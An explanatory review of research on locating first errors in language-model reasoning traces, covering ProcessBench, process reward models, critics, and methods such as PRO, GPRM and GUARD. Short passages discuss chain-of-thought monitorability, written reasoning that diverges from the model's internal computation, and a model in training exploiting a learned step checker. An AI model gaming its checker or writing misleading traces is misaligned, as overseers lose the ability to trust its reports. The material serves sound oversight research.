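# Where errors begin and spread in a model's chain of reasoning

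## Steps, first errors and two ways of checking

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Current models usually write out their working before answering a hard problem. Researchers call this a chain of thought, or reasoning trace, and it can run from a few lines to many pages. A trace may contain mistakes even when the answer is right, and the mistake behind a wrong answer may come much earlier in the trace. People who train and supervise these models therefore want to know where an error began and what happened to it afterwards. Most of the research uses mathematics and science problems because a reader can usually determine whether a given line is true.

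### How a model writes a trace

The model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. The network takes in the problem and everything written so far and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. For a problem x and a trace made of tokens y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on, the probability of the whole trace is a product, which *Self-Reflective Generation at Test Time* (2025) writes in compact form and which spelled out looks like this:

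P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

Every factor depends on all the earlier tokens, so a false line in the third paragraph is part of the input to everything after it, just as the true lines are. The model cannot go back and delete the false line, and *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) treats this as a basic weakness of autoregressive generation. The model can still write a later line that contradicts the false one and continue from there.

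The text is also part of the computation. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes it as working memory. In a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all leading models, information for each token moves up through a fixed stack of layers. It can get from the upper layers back to the lower ones only through a token the model has written. A long enough chain of dependent calculations therefore has to pass through the text at some point, which is the main reason to expect that an overseer can learn something by reading it.

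A checker needs units smaller than the whole trace, usually steps, meaning paragraphs or numbered lines. Paragraph breaks are unreliable because some models break after every line and others hardly at all. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a collection of maths solutions in which experts marked the first wrong step, used a language model to redivide the solutions so that each step held one complete piece of reasoning. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) had its models number their steps as they wrote. How a trace is divided affects the results, because a step that combines four operations can only pass or fail as a whole.

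### A wrong sign

One ProcessBench problem asks for the whole number n between 0 and 180 for which cos n° = cos 568°. A small open model, Qwen2-7B-Instruct, produced this solution (the benchmark counts steps from 0):

- Step 0 recalls that cosine repeats every 360°, which is true.
- Step 1 subtracts 360° from 568° and concludes that cos 568° = cos 208°. This is also true.
- Step 2 needs an angle below 180° and applies the rule cos θ = cos(180° − θ), turning cos 208° into cos(−28°). The rule is false. The correct one is cos(180° − θ) = −cos θ.
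- Step 3 uses the fact that cos(−θ) = cos θ to turn cos(−28°) into cos 28°. The fact is true and the model applies it properly.

That leads to n = 28. The right answer is 152, because cos θ = cos(360° − θ) and 360 − 208 = 152. Both cos 208° and cos 152° are about −0.883, while cos 28° is about +0.883.

Step 3 is an example of propagation, in which an otherwise sound step uses an earlier error as a premise. Zheng and colleagues think there is no clear answer to whether such a step is itself correct. If a solution computes x = 2 where x should be 3, the algebra that follows can be valid but use the wrong number. They therefore ask only for the earliest error, and *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) does the same for the same reason.

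The first error is the earliest step that makes a false claim or an invalid inference. Annotators differ on some borderline cases. ProcessBench counts a missing justification as an error if it affects the solution's validity. Yeadon and colleagues do not mark a plausible claim as false merely because the model gave no proof. They also allow a model to try an approach, find it inadequate and drop it, provided that it asserts nothing false along the way. The same trace could therefore have different first errors under the two sets of rules.

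### Three places where the error can be

"Where is the error?" can also refer to the decisive step, after which the model's chance of reaching the right answer drops most, or to the point of exposure, the first step where a checker can see that something is wrong.

An invented example shows how the three differ. Suppose a model is asked how many block lengths are possible if a 364-day calendar is cut into equal blocks, each a whole number of days long. The correct answer is 12, the number of divisors of 364. The model writes the five steps below. The last column gives a made-up continuation value for each step, which is the probability that the model ends with the correct answer if it carries on from that point.

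| Step | What the model writes | Continuation value after the step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The length must divide 364, and 364 = 4 × 91. | 90% |
| 2 | 91 is prime. | 70% |
| 3 | So 364 = 2² × 91, which has (2 + 1) × (1 + 1) = 6 divisors. | 20% |
| 4 | They are 1, 2, 4, 91, 182 and 364. | 15% |
| 5 | As a check on the total, 52 blocks of 7 days make 364 days. The answer is 6. | 0% |

The first error is at step 2, which claims that 91 is prime, although 91 = 7 × 13. The chance of success falls only moderately there, assuming this model often goes back and tests small factors. It falls most at step 3, where the model puts the false claim into a formula and gets a definite number. Step 3 is therefore the decisive step, even though its inference is valid given step 2. A checker who also believes 91 is prime would find no error until step 5, where blocks of 7 days fit the calendar but 7 is missing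 from the list.

A checker who tries dividing 91 by 7 would catch the error at step 2. So where the error is exposed depends on who is checking, and the decisive step depends on how this particular model tends to continue. Only the first error depends on the text alone. Yeadon and colleagues labelled the first error partly for that reason, because naming the step most responsible for the answer would need a second, less reliable judgement about causes.

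Researchers can estimate continuation values by cutting a trace at some point and having the model finish it many times. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) reports a close variant on competition maths problems. At cuts about a thousand tokens apart, a 7-billion-parameter model had to answer immediately, 100 times per cut. In traces that ended correctly, the success rate mostly rose, with occasional reversals. In failed traces it stayed low and fluctuated, so a single clean drop like the one in the table may be hard to find in practice.

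*CORRECT* (2025) and *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), which study agents (models that act through tools over many steps), define "decisive" differently. They call a step decisive if correcting it would have turned failure into success, and they look for the earliest such step. In the calendar problem, that is step 2.

Even under that rule, these places can differ in real runs. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had Anthropic's Claude read failed agent runs and mark where each error entered. People had already labeled the decisive step in 88 of the runs, and Claude's mark came earlier than theirs in 37 of them. Across all 95 failed runs, the error typically entered 18% of the way through, and the median distance from there to the visible symptom was 67% of the run. These figures depend on Claude's judgment, and it rated its confidence as high for only 38 of the runs.

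Errors are exposed late because a checker that reads forwards tests whether each step follows from the problem and the steps it has already accepted. It accepts a plausible but false step and rejects a later one instead. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) adds a test of whether each step can support the next one, then searches for the source of the error by repairing candidate steps. On an arithmetic task of adjustable depth, this method was about level with a forward-only checker on the shortest problems (98% against 99%). On the deepest problems, it scored 57% and the forward-only checker scored 47%.

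### The arithmetic of compounding and repair

To illustrate with invented rates, suppose that each step has a 1% chance of introducing an error, independently of the others, and that no error is ever repaired. The probability that 100 steps are all correct is then 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) attributes a version of this argument that counts tokens to the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who concluded in 2023 that models of this kind were "doomed". *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula to calculate how long a run can be. With accuracy p per step, the chance of a flawless run falls to s after about ln s / ln p steps. It falls to 50% after about 69 steps at 99% accuracy and after about 693 at 99.9%, so a small gain in accuracy per step allows a much longer run.

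Now give every later step a 10% chance of repairing an outstanding error. If p is the probability that the chain is in a correct state after one step, then after the next step it is

0.99 × p + 0.10 × (1 − p).

This settles at 0.10 / 0.11, about 91%, and has nearly reached that level after 100 steps. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) derives the same limit for a model that revises its answer over several rounds. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (Gan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) builds a step checker on the general case, in which a network estimates separate break and repair probabilities for each step. Fixing the repair probability at zero made the checker worse in all four of the paper's evaluations, by between 0.8 and 3.3 points.

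At these invented rates, about 37 of 100 such chains never contain an error, 54 contain an error but still end in a correct state, and 9 end in a wrong state. If the final state decides the answer, checking only answers passes 91 chains. A perfect search for first errors flags 63, including the 54 that end correctly.

Real rates are not constant, and the result is sensitive to them. With a 1% chance of repair, the 91% becomes 57%. Sinha and colleagues had models keep a running total over many turns and planted wrong totals in the history. They scored each turn only on whether the model updated the previous total correctly, so an inherited mistake did not count against it. Accuracy still fell as the share of planted errors rose, so old errors made new ones more likely. Models that wrote a chain of thought at each turn did not show the effect. Arbuzov and colleagues raise a different objection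 to the original argument. They think that only 5% to 10% of tokens carry real risk, so reliability depends on a limited number of key decisions, though they concede that nobody has yet measured the quantities in their model together on one benchmark. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) found some repair in every model tested.

### Reward models, critics and probes

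An outcome reward model (ORM) gives one score to a whole solution. In this field, developers train it on complete solutions, each labeled by whether its final answer is right. When the correct answer is known, a short program that compares it with the solution's final answer can replace the learned model.

A process reward model (PRM) scores each step. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* notes that the name covers two quantities, the probability that a step is correct and the probability that the trace will still reach the right answer. A good model of the first quantity would score step 2 of the calendar problem near zero, while a good model of the second would give it 70%.

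A critic is a general language model prompted to read a solution and report its errors, and it can give reasons. When Zheng and colleagues gave the cosine solution to QwQ-32B-Preview, it tested the suspect rule with 30°, found that cos 150° and cos 30° have opposite signs, and reported an error in step 2.

A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property, such as correctness, from a model's activations, which are the numbers the network computes as it processes text. It can therefore detect information that is missing from the written words.

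A model's written steps need not match the computation that produced its answer. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) describes a multiple-choice physics question on which a Llama model's written calculation arrived at 0.5 m/s, while its internal probability for the correct option, 1.58 m/s, stayed at 89% or more through all 15 steps. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, found that models often settle on an answer well before the trace ends, and that further steps then leave its probability unchanged. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) found a mismatch on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, but the text followed the activations more closely on tasks where the answer emerged gradually. The first error in a trace is therefore an error in the written argument, and it may not have caused the final answer.

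An overseer has to choose whether to use these tools to check the final answer, each step, or both, and the right choice may depend on whether the result is used as a reward in training. Comparing the final answer with a trusted one takes little compute. *VeriGate* (2026) notes that this check is hard to game but doesn't show which steps were useful. It would reject the cosine solution without identifying the sign error, and it would accept any chain that recovered from an error or reached the right answer by luck. A step checker can identify the sign error, but it is usually a learned model with its own errors and biases, which a model in training may learn to exploit.

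## ProcessBench: finding the first wrong step in a maths solution

A step checker can trace an error only if it identifies the right step. Testing this requires solutions whose first error is already reliably known. Zheng and colleagues at Alibaba's Qwen team released ProcessBench in 2024, with 3,400 solutions that experts had checked for the first error. Developers of step checkers still report scores on it.

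### Building the benchmark

The problems come from four existing collections: GSM8K (grade-school word problems), MATH (competition problems), and OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH (both largely Olympiad level). Twelve open models from the Qwen and Llama families, with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, wrote the solutions. Zheng and colleagues chose equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong final answers, 200 of each kind for GSM8K and 500 of each kind for every other collection.

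People with doctoral-level expertise in mathematics then looked for the first error in each solution. All had passed a proficiency test, but many hesitated over Olympiad problems they were unsure how to solve, so the team gave them reference solutions. Three experts read each solution. If they disagreed, a fourth and then a fifth joined, until three had given the same verdict. The team discarded solutions on which no three of the five agreed, as well as the few (under 1%) that had a wrong answer but no error the experts could find.

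The team discarded about 30% of the solutions because the experts did not reach agreement. Even among the flawed Omni-MATH solutions the team kept, the first three experts all named the same step only 48% of the time, compared with 67% for GSM8K. The benchmark therefore leaves out many of the cases where the first error is hardest to locate, and its scores probably overstate somewhat how well checkers perform.

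A checker reads the problem and the solution and returns the number of the earliest wrong step, or −1 if it finds no error. Let a be the share of flawed solutions for which it names exactly the experts' step, and b the share of sound solutions for which it returns −1. The score is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2ab / (a + b)

The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two accuracies, so it falls closer to the lower one. On Omni-MATH, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct passed 90.5% of the sound solutions but found the first wrong step in only 28.2% of the flawed ones. Its F1 score is 43.0, while the ordinary average would be 59.4. A checker that never reports an error scores zero. Naming step 3 when the experts chose step 2 counts the same as missing the error.

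The experts labeled only the first error because the status of later steps is ambiguous once a solution contains a false premise. This keeps the task well defined, but it leaves researchers with few labels for the steps after an error. PRM800K, an earlier collection of human step labels, also has few of these. Gan and colleagues wanted to test whether their checker could recognise a repair, but found too few examples in public data. They instead had a language model, Qwen3-32B, judge the steps, and built about 10,000 pairs of steps from its judgments.

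### Early errors, and errors behind right answers

First errors cluster in the early steps. On GSM8K and MATH, a large share fall in steps 0 to 3, and on the two Olympiad-level collections, in steps 1 to 5. The clustering is less striking because the solutions are short. Flawed ones average 5.3 steps on GSM8K and about 9 on the Olympiad-level collections. Some clustering would also appear even if every step were equally risky, because a solution that goes wrong early cannot have its first error late. If each step of a nine-step solution had a 10% chance of introducing an error, about 67% of first errors would fall in the first five steps, which make up 56% of the solution.

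The experts also found errors in many solutions with the right answer, and more of them on harder problems:

| Collection | Correct-answer solutions | With at least one error | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 200 | 7 | 3.5% |
| MATH | 500 | 94 | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 500 | 161 | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH | 500 | 259 | 51.8% |

In total, a simple comparison of answers would pass 521 of the benchmark's 2,221 flawed solutions. The rate rose with difficulty for all the models, and none was notably worse than the others. The percentages come from models from 2024 or earlier, so they don't describe current ones. They also depend on the labeling rules, since the only flaw in some of the 521 may be a missing justification rather than a false statement.

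### Scores then and now

The PRMs others had released by 2024 did badly. Math-Shepherd, whose training labels record how often continuations from a step reach the right answer, averaged 31.5 over the four collections. Zheng and colleagues suggest this is because the labels depend on the model that wrote the continuations, so they may not suit solutions by other models, and because a wrong step can still lead to a right answer. Their own PRM, trained on PRM800K's human labels, reached 56.5.

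Scores varied widely among general models prompted as critics. Qwen2-7B-Instruct, which generated the faulty cosine solution, scored 13.6. GPT-4o scored 61.9, and o1-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers, scored 87.9. A critic can work through a step before judging it, whereas the PRMs in this comparison scored each step directly. Zheng and colleagues think this difference explains much of the critics' advantage.

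PRMs have improved since then, partly by doing the same. In *GPRM*, Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained a PRM that writes an analysis of each step and then labels it correct or incorrect. The 4-billion-parameter version scored 74.3 on ProcessBench and the 14-billion-parameter version scored 75.8. Their text presents GPRM as better than proprietary models including o1-mini, but gives o1-mini's result only for a different benchmark. Their table shows o1-mini 12 points ahead of the larger GPRM on ProcessBench.

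| Checker | Type | GSM8K | Omni-MATH | Average of all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd 7B | PRM | 47.9 | 23.8 | 31.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | PRM | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 |
| GPT-4o | Critic | 79.2 | 53.5 | 61.9 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Critic | 88.0 | 61.3 | 71.5 |
| GPRM-14B | PRM with written analysis | 74.7 | 75.3 | 75.8 |
| o1-mini | Critic | 93.2 | 82.4 | 87.9 |

Reasoning models have improved a lot since o1-mini, so its score of 87.9 is a minimum for what a critic can do now. The table does show that a specialised checker from 2026 can trail a general reasoning model from 2024. However, GPRM's scores vary far less across difficulty levels than those of the older PRMs, and it is small enough to run over many traces on modest hardware.

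*PRMBench* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) tested step checkers on 6,216 items in nine categories, such as circular reasoning, contradictions between steps and missing conditions. For eight of the categories, GPT-4o inserted errors into correct solutions. The ninth contains only correct solutions, to test whether checkers accept several routes to the same answer. People scored 83.8 and the best models 68.8. In 2026, GPRM-14B reached 74.6.

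PRMBench also found a bias towards approving steps. Two PRMs, ReasonEval-7B and RLHFlow-DeepSeek-8B, accepted about 95% of correct steps but caught only 21% and 13% of wrong ones. Several PRMs, but not the proprietary critics, were also worse at catching errors near the start of a solution, where ProcessBench's first errors are concentrated.

A checker can be good at picking right answers but bad at locating errors. Song and colleagues had seven PRMs each choose the best of eight solutions to the same problem. The PRMs' success rates ranged from 72.7% to 75.1%, and their ranking was almost unrelated to their ranking on PRMBench. Math-Shepherd had the lowest PRMBench score of the seven but came second at choosing solutions. Gan and colleagues found something similar when they trained their checker on answer labels alone instead of on both answer and step labels. Its score for choosing among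 finished solutions fell by 0.2 points, while its ProcessBench score fell from 65.8 to 56.2. With step labels alone it scored 58.3 on ProcessBench, so both kinds of label helped it find first errors.

### Why checking forwards can name the wrong step

A checker that reads forwards may accept a plausible false step and object only to a later consequence. Language models make this mistake even when they can see the whole solution. In *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025) asked six models to find the first error in wrong solutions to maths problems. When the error was a misreading of the question, the models tended to name a step well after it. They showed no such delay with calculation and unit-conversion errors. Giving the models a reference solution helped only partly, raising the rate at which GPT-4o found the exact step from 54% to 64% on grade-school problems.

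Wang and colleagues, in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, propose a method called PRO (Progression-aware Reasoning Origin) that gives each step i two tests:

- The incoming test, Iᵢ, equals 1 if the problem and the accepted earlier steps support step i, and 0 otherwise.
- The outgoing test, Oᵢ, equals 1 if step i is a valid basis for step i + 1, and 0 otherwise. The last step passes automatically.

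A forward-only checker stops at F, the first step where I = 0. PRO also stops at a mismatch, a step where I = 1 and O = 0. It therefore stops at E (for exposure), the first step that meets either condition.

Wang and colleagues prove that E never comes later than F and sometimes comes earlier. This follows from the definitions, because every step that stops the forward-only checker also stops PRO. They also prove that no rule based only on incoming tests can find E in every trace. Their proof uses two traces in which every step passes the incoming test, but in one of them the first step fails the outgoing test. Because the incoming results are identical, any rule based only on them must give the same answer for both traces, even though E is different.

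Neither theorem shows that E is closer than F to the first error. A mismatch means that two neighbouring steps do not fit together, but as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, it does not show which one is wrong. In the cosine solution, step 1 (cos 568° = cos 208°) is true and step 2 applies a false rule. A competent forward-only checker correctly rejects step 2. The outgoing test can fail at step 1 because step 2 does not validly follow from it. If that happens, E is one step too early.

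The outgoing test also looks only one step ahead. In the calendar problem, if the checker treats 91 as prime, the test fails at step 4 because that step's list of divisors conflicts with the 7-day blocks in step 5. This is one step sooner than with forward checking, but still two steps after the error.

PRO therefore uses E only as a starting point. It splits the two mismatched steps into smaller pieces and checks them again. If the conflict remains, a language model reads the whole trace and proposes possible sources. PRO keeps up to five candidates, including E, and rewrites each one to see whether the conflict disappears. The model then picks the most likely source.

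Most of the benefit depends on the final choice among candidates. On GSM8K problems with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct as the underlying model, full PRO scored 79.1, but it scored 57.8 without that choice. A version that also lacked the outgoing test and the splitting did better, at 68.6. Finding more mismatches without a way to work out their source made localisation worse.

The full PRO method had little advantage over GoV, an existing forward-only checker, on GSM8K. With Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, both found the first error in 68.1% of flawed solutions. With DeepSeek-V3.2, PRO found it in two more of the 207 flawed solutions than GoV did. PRO's advantage was larger on medical reasoning with inserted errors, where it found 40.0% of the errors with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, compared with 27.6% for GoV. However, PRO passed only 71.1% of the sound medical traces, while GoV passed 81.8%.

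One of the medical traces concerns a boy with type 1 diabetes. The inserted error is an unsupported causal claim in step 2. Steps 3 and 4 are plausible, but step 5 mentions "furosemide-producing beta cells", although beta cells make insulin and furosemide is a drug. GoV flagged step 5, while PRO identified step 2 as the source. Step 5 does contain a real mistake, but fixing only that step would leave the earlier claim in place.

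### Using later steps and marking premises

Forward checking can also mark a step as wrong too early, because an odd step that looks like a mistake may turn out to be useful several lines later. GPRM addresses this by including all the later steps in its input when it judges a step, along with the problem, the earlier steps and its verdicts on them. It checks whether the step is consistent with what came before, whether later steps use it sensibly, whether it is valid in itself and whether it still helps solve the problem.

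Zhang and colleagues found that, without the later steps, the checker located the first error in 49.2% of cases, named the wrong step in 37.6% and missed the error in the rest. With the later steps, it named the wrong step in 15.7% of cases. They attribute most of the improvement to the checker no longer penalising useful detours. Removing the later steps from GPRM-4B after its first stage of training lowered its ProcessBench score from 72.3 to 56.3 but its PRMBench score by only 1.3 points, so the benefit depends heavily on the task.

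In the second stage of training, Zhang and colleagues extended flawed traces only with continuations that ended in a wrong answer. That could teach the checker to treat a wrong final answer as evidence of an earlier error, which would not help with the 521 ProcessBench solutions that reach the right answer despite an error. The method also needs a finished trace. For a solution that already exists, reading the later steps added about 10% to the number of tokens processed. When the checker guided a model step by step, every candidate step first needed a complete continuation, and the total rose by 72%.

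GPRM was trained only on mathematics, but its training transferred to agents to some degree. Agent Error Bench contains failed runs of agents that do household tasks in a simulator, shop on a mock website or answer research questions. GPRM-14B found the earliest error in 54% of these runs. AgentDebug, a purpose-built method using GPT-4.1, found it in 45%, and GPT-4.1 with a direct prompt found it in 28%. Zhang and colleagues have not tested whether catching these errors makes agents succeed more often.

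Another approach is to give the checker less text. In *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025) first have a language model mark each step's premises, the smallest set of earlier steps needed to verify it. The model then checks the step's logic against those premises alone, so irrelevant text cannot affect the result. The larger models they tested found roughly 90% or more of the true premises.

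The links between steps can also be used to label the steps after the first error. Mukherjee and colleagues call a mistake within a step a native error. A step that is valid in itself but has a faulty premise is an accumulation error, their term for propagation. In the cosine solution, step 2 is a native error and step 3 is an accumulation error. Once the native errors are known, a program can find the accumulation errors by following the links.

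On wrong GSM8K solutions, Llama 3.1 70B classified 58% of steps correctly when given the full text and 75% when given marked premises. For accumulation errors alone, its accuracy rose from 12% to 58%. But it also raised more false alarms with marked premises, and its accuracy on correct solutions to the harder MATH problems fell from 96% to 78%. The reference labels came from another model, o1-preview. Two of the researchers checked 71 samples and disagreed with its error labels in 5.

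A method that labels each step more accurately may not be better at finding the first error. When Wang and colleagues ran the premise method on ProcessBench's GSM8K problems, it located fewer first errors than GoV with all four models they tried. With two of them, it also did worse than a critic that read the whole solution once.

Mukherjee and colleagues found that deliberately inserted errors are easier to spot than natural ones. Given the full text, GPT-4o classified 75% of steps correctly in GSM8K solutions with inserted errors, but only 54% in solutions that had gone wrong naturally. PRMBench, the medical test of PRO and the first stage of GPRM's training all rely on inserted errors, so their results may not apply to mistakes models make on their own. ProcessBench avoids this limitation because models made all of its errors while trying to solve the problems.

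### What kind of mistake the first error is

ProcessBench does not record error types, because Zheng and colleagues considered it impractical to categorise the mistakes. If many first errors were arithmetic mistakes, a calculator could find them reliably and with little computation. In *Curbing Error Propagation in Reasoning Agents via Scoped Arithmetic Feedback*, Su and Su (2026) ran a program on all 3,400 solutions to extract equations and evaluate them exactly. In one GSM8K solution, it caught the line 50 + 70 + 140 + 240 = 400, where the correct total is 500. This was the step the experts had marked.

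The program found a false equation at the first error in only 27 of the 2,221 flawed solutions, or 1.2%. Even a perfect system for deciding which of its alarms to trust could locate at most those 27 first errors.

The program extracted 91,940 candidate expressions but could evaluate only 2,217, because it does not handle variables, units or approximations. It found 122 of those 2,217 to be false. It would miss a slip in a line such as 3x + 5x = 9x, so its results do not measure how many first errors are arithmetic slips.

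A false equation can also be part of valid reasoning. In one OlympiadBench solution, the program flagged −3 = 1, which the model had derived to rule out a case by contradiction. When the program raised an alarm on a flawed solution, its first alarm came after the step the experts marked as the first error in 34 solutions and on that step in 26. The program could not have tested the false rule in the cosine solution, cos θ = cos(180° − θ), because it contains a variable.

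## Where the first error falls in long reasoning traces

The flawed solutions in ProcessBench average between 5 and 9 steps, and most of their first errors come early. Reasoning models, which developers train to work at length before answering, can write hundreds of paragraphs and try several approaches to one problem. An early mistake can therefore spread through more text, but the model also has more chances to correct it.

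### Failure onsets in a small reasoning model

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning*, looked for the point where traces go wrong. They studied traces from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on the outputs of the much larger DeepSeek-R1, on problems from the AMC and AIME, two American school mathematics competitions. They split each trace into segments at blank lines. Google's Gemini 3 Pro then judged whether each segment was valid, and people checked the quality of its judgments.

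Let O(sₖ) be 1 if segment k is valid and 0 if it is not. A failure onset is a segment where

O(sₖ₋₁) = 1 and O(sₖ) = 0.

Each switch from valid to invalid reasoning counts as an onset, so a trace can have several onsets, and only the earliest can be its first error.

More than 85% of error onsets fell in the first 30% of the trace. Among the failed traces, 43.5% had exactly one invalid segment, although failed traces were much longer than successful ones. This is possible because the judge assessed each segment in light of the earlier ones, so a segment that reasoned properly from a false premise could count as valid even though it propagated the error. Zhu and colleagues call the long, locally sensible text after an onset an "epistemic spiral".

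They also measured the model's uncertainty with entropy. If the model gives token v the probability P(v), the entropy at that point is

H = −Σ P(v) log P(v), summed over all tokens v.

Entropy (H), calculated with natural logarithms, is about 0.06 when one token has a 99% chance and another has 1%, and about 0.69 when two tokens are equally likely. Average entropy per segment rose sharply at the onsets and was higher in invalid segments than in valid ones. Entropy may therefore help detect errors without an answer key, but it can also rise when the model is choosing between two good methods.

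Zhu and colleagues returned to the last valid segment before an error began and had the model continue from there several times. In just over 20% of failed traces, at least one new continuation reached the right answer. That share depends on the number of attempts. If each continuation had a 5% chance of success, at least one of 4 attempts would succeed about 19% of the time, and at least one of 32 about 81%.

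In the other failed traces, every new continuation failed, even though each started before the error. The continuation value was probably already low at that point, so the error's onset may not have been the decisive step. Many of the problems were hard for this model, which solves 13% to 20% of AIME problems.

### What the 85% figure measures

An error's relative position depends on how much the model writes after it. An error at segment 20 is 50% of the way through a 40-segment trace but only 20% of the way through a 100-segment one. Zhu and colleagues found that failed traces continue long after the onset, so dividing by total length makes the onset appear earlier. The 85% figure is a fair guide to where to look in a finished, failed trace, but much weaker evidence that the model is more likely to make a mistake in its opening paragraphs than later.

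The labels also depend partly on the outcome. A segment counts as invalid if it introduces an error that prevents the model from reaching the correct answer, so an error that the model soon corrects may not count. Once an early error has ruled out the correct answer, the judge may also be less likely to count a later one. These effects could make damaging errors look rarer and earlier than errors in general.

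Zhu and colleagues counted all error onsets, not only first errors. If every step carried equal risk, only about 30% of these onsets would fall in the first 30% of a trace. Equal risk therefore can't explain the early clustering they found, though it could explain some of the clustering in ProcessBench. Their result must have another cause, such as the choice of method near the start, the long text after an error or the labeling rule.

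Larger models show early clustering too. *Thinking Traps in Long Chain-of-Thought* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) examined traces from four reasoning models with 4 billion to 120 billion parameters. Another language model, which was given the correct answers, looked for the earliest "wrong commitment", meaning a false assumption, unjustified leap or improper simplification that restricts the later reasoning. Of these commitments, 44.4% fell in the first fifth of the trace, again measured relative to total length. In a sample of 484 failures, 93% of the smallest model's failures contained a wrong commitment that it never revised, compared with 80% of the largest model's.

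*AbductionBench* (2026) reports early signs of failure outside mathematics, in abductive reasoning (inferring an explanation from evidence). Across eight models, chains that ended in a wrong answer had more unresolved contradictions from the first steps, before the model had settled on a hypothesis.

### GUARD

Zhu and colleagues used the entropy spikes to build GUARD, a method that intervenes while the model is writing. At the start of each paragraph, GUARD checks whether the entropy of the next token is above the 90th percentile of the values so far in the same trace. If it is, GUARD generates three continuations of up to 200 tokens. One continues normally, one begins with "Wait," and one begins with "Let me reconsider:". GUARD keeps the continuation with the lowest average entropy.

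GUARD also has a rule for the end of the trace. Once the model has used 80% of its 10,000-token budget, GUARD ends the reasoning and makes the model answer the next time it is about to write "Wait".

With GUARD, average accuracy over eight benchmarks rose from 36.2% to 45.0% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, 51.3% to 59.8% for a 7-billion-parameter model and 61.8% to 71.3% for a 32-billion-parameter one. The traces became only 11% to 14% longer. But when Zhu and colleagues removed the rule for the end of the trace, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 53.0%, only 1.7 points above its score without GUARD. On AIME problems, that model's ordinary traces averaged at least 8,000 tokens, so many probably reached the limit before giving an answer. Much of the gain may therefore come from making the model answer in time. Removing any one of the three continuations also lowered accuracy by 2.7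 to 5.5 points, so the early interventions seem to contribute.

In one of the paper's examples, the error comes late. The 7-billion-parameter model had to find the wavelength of light from a hydrogen atom that drops from energy level 100 to level 99. It correctly calculated 4.49 cm, then rejected the result because the wavelength seemed far too long for atomic light. It spent the rest of the trace looking for a mistake that did not exist. With GUARD, the model checked how wavelength changes at high energy levels and kept its answer. A search for an early false step would miss the main error in the original trace, which was rejecting a correct result.

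### Weak openings

Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, asked how well the opening of a trace predicts the final answer. They sampled 64 traces for each of 60 AIME questions and left out questions that the model always or never solved. Their "first step" runs until the model first switches direction with a word such as "Alternatively", so it can contain a whole attempt. The researchers stopped the model there, made it answer, and called the first step correct if that answer was right.

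When the first step was incorrect in this sense, the accuracy of the full trace was 40% lower on average. The gap was 43% on the hardest questions and 33% on the easiest, so differences in difficulty do not explain all of it. But an incorrect first step may contain no false claim if the model only changed direction before it had worked out enough to answer. The experiment measures how far a good opening has brought the model towards the solution, which is closer to continuation value than to the position of the first error.

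In a second experiment, Liao and colleagues changed the opening directly. They removed the sentences that stated the answer from the model's correct final write-up and used the rest as the start of a new trace. In one version, they also changed the answer by 1 or 10 wherever it remained in the working. They then added "Alternatively" and let the model continue. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B reached the right answer 94.8% of the time from the correct opening and 28.5% from the altered one. Accuracy fell less for the 32-billion-parameter version, from 100% to 85.8%, and for Qwen3-235B-A22B, the largest model tested, from 100% to 78.7%.

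These results show that a wrong opening can cause a wrong answer, especially in smaller models. Liao and colleagues did not insert the same error later in the trace, so the results don't show whether an opening error does more harm than a later one.

The opening of a trace does help predict whether its final answer will be correct. For each problem, Liao and colleagues generated 64 openings of 512 tokens each, scored them with a process reward model (PRM) and finished only the 16 highest-scoring ones. A majority vote over those 16 was about as accurate as a vote over 64 full traces and used less than 30% of the tokens. It was only 0.9 to 3.3 points more accurate than using 16 ordinary traces, across six models.

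### Second attempts

Long traces often contain more than one solution, which should give the model a chance to catch an early mistake. In *FoE* ("Forest of Errors"), Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026) compared the first solution in a trace with the later ones, using five reasoning models on AIME 2025 and GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

The analysis left out traces in which both the first solution and the later ones were right. In the remaining AIME traces, later solutions replaced a right answer with a wrong one 13% to 19% of the time and a wrong answer with a right one only 4% to 7% of the time. On GPQA Diamond, the ranges were 14% to 21% and 1% to 3%. These figures imply that later solutions corrected a wrong first solution about 5% to 8% of the time on AIME and 1% to 4% on GPQA Diamond. The figures don't show how often a right first solution was lost, because they exclude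 the traces that stayed right. The risk from a second attempt may therefore be smaller than the 13% to 21% range suggests.

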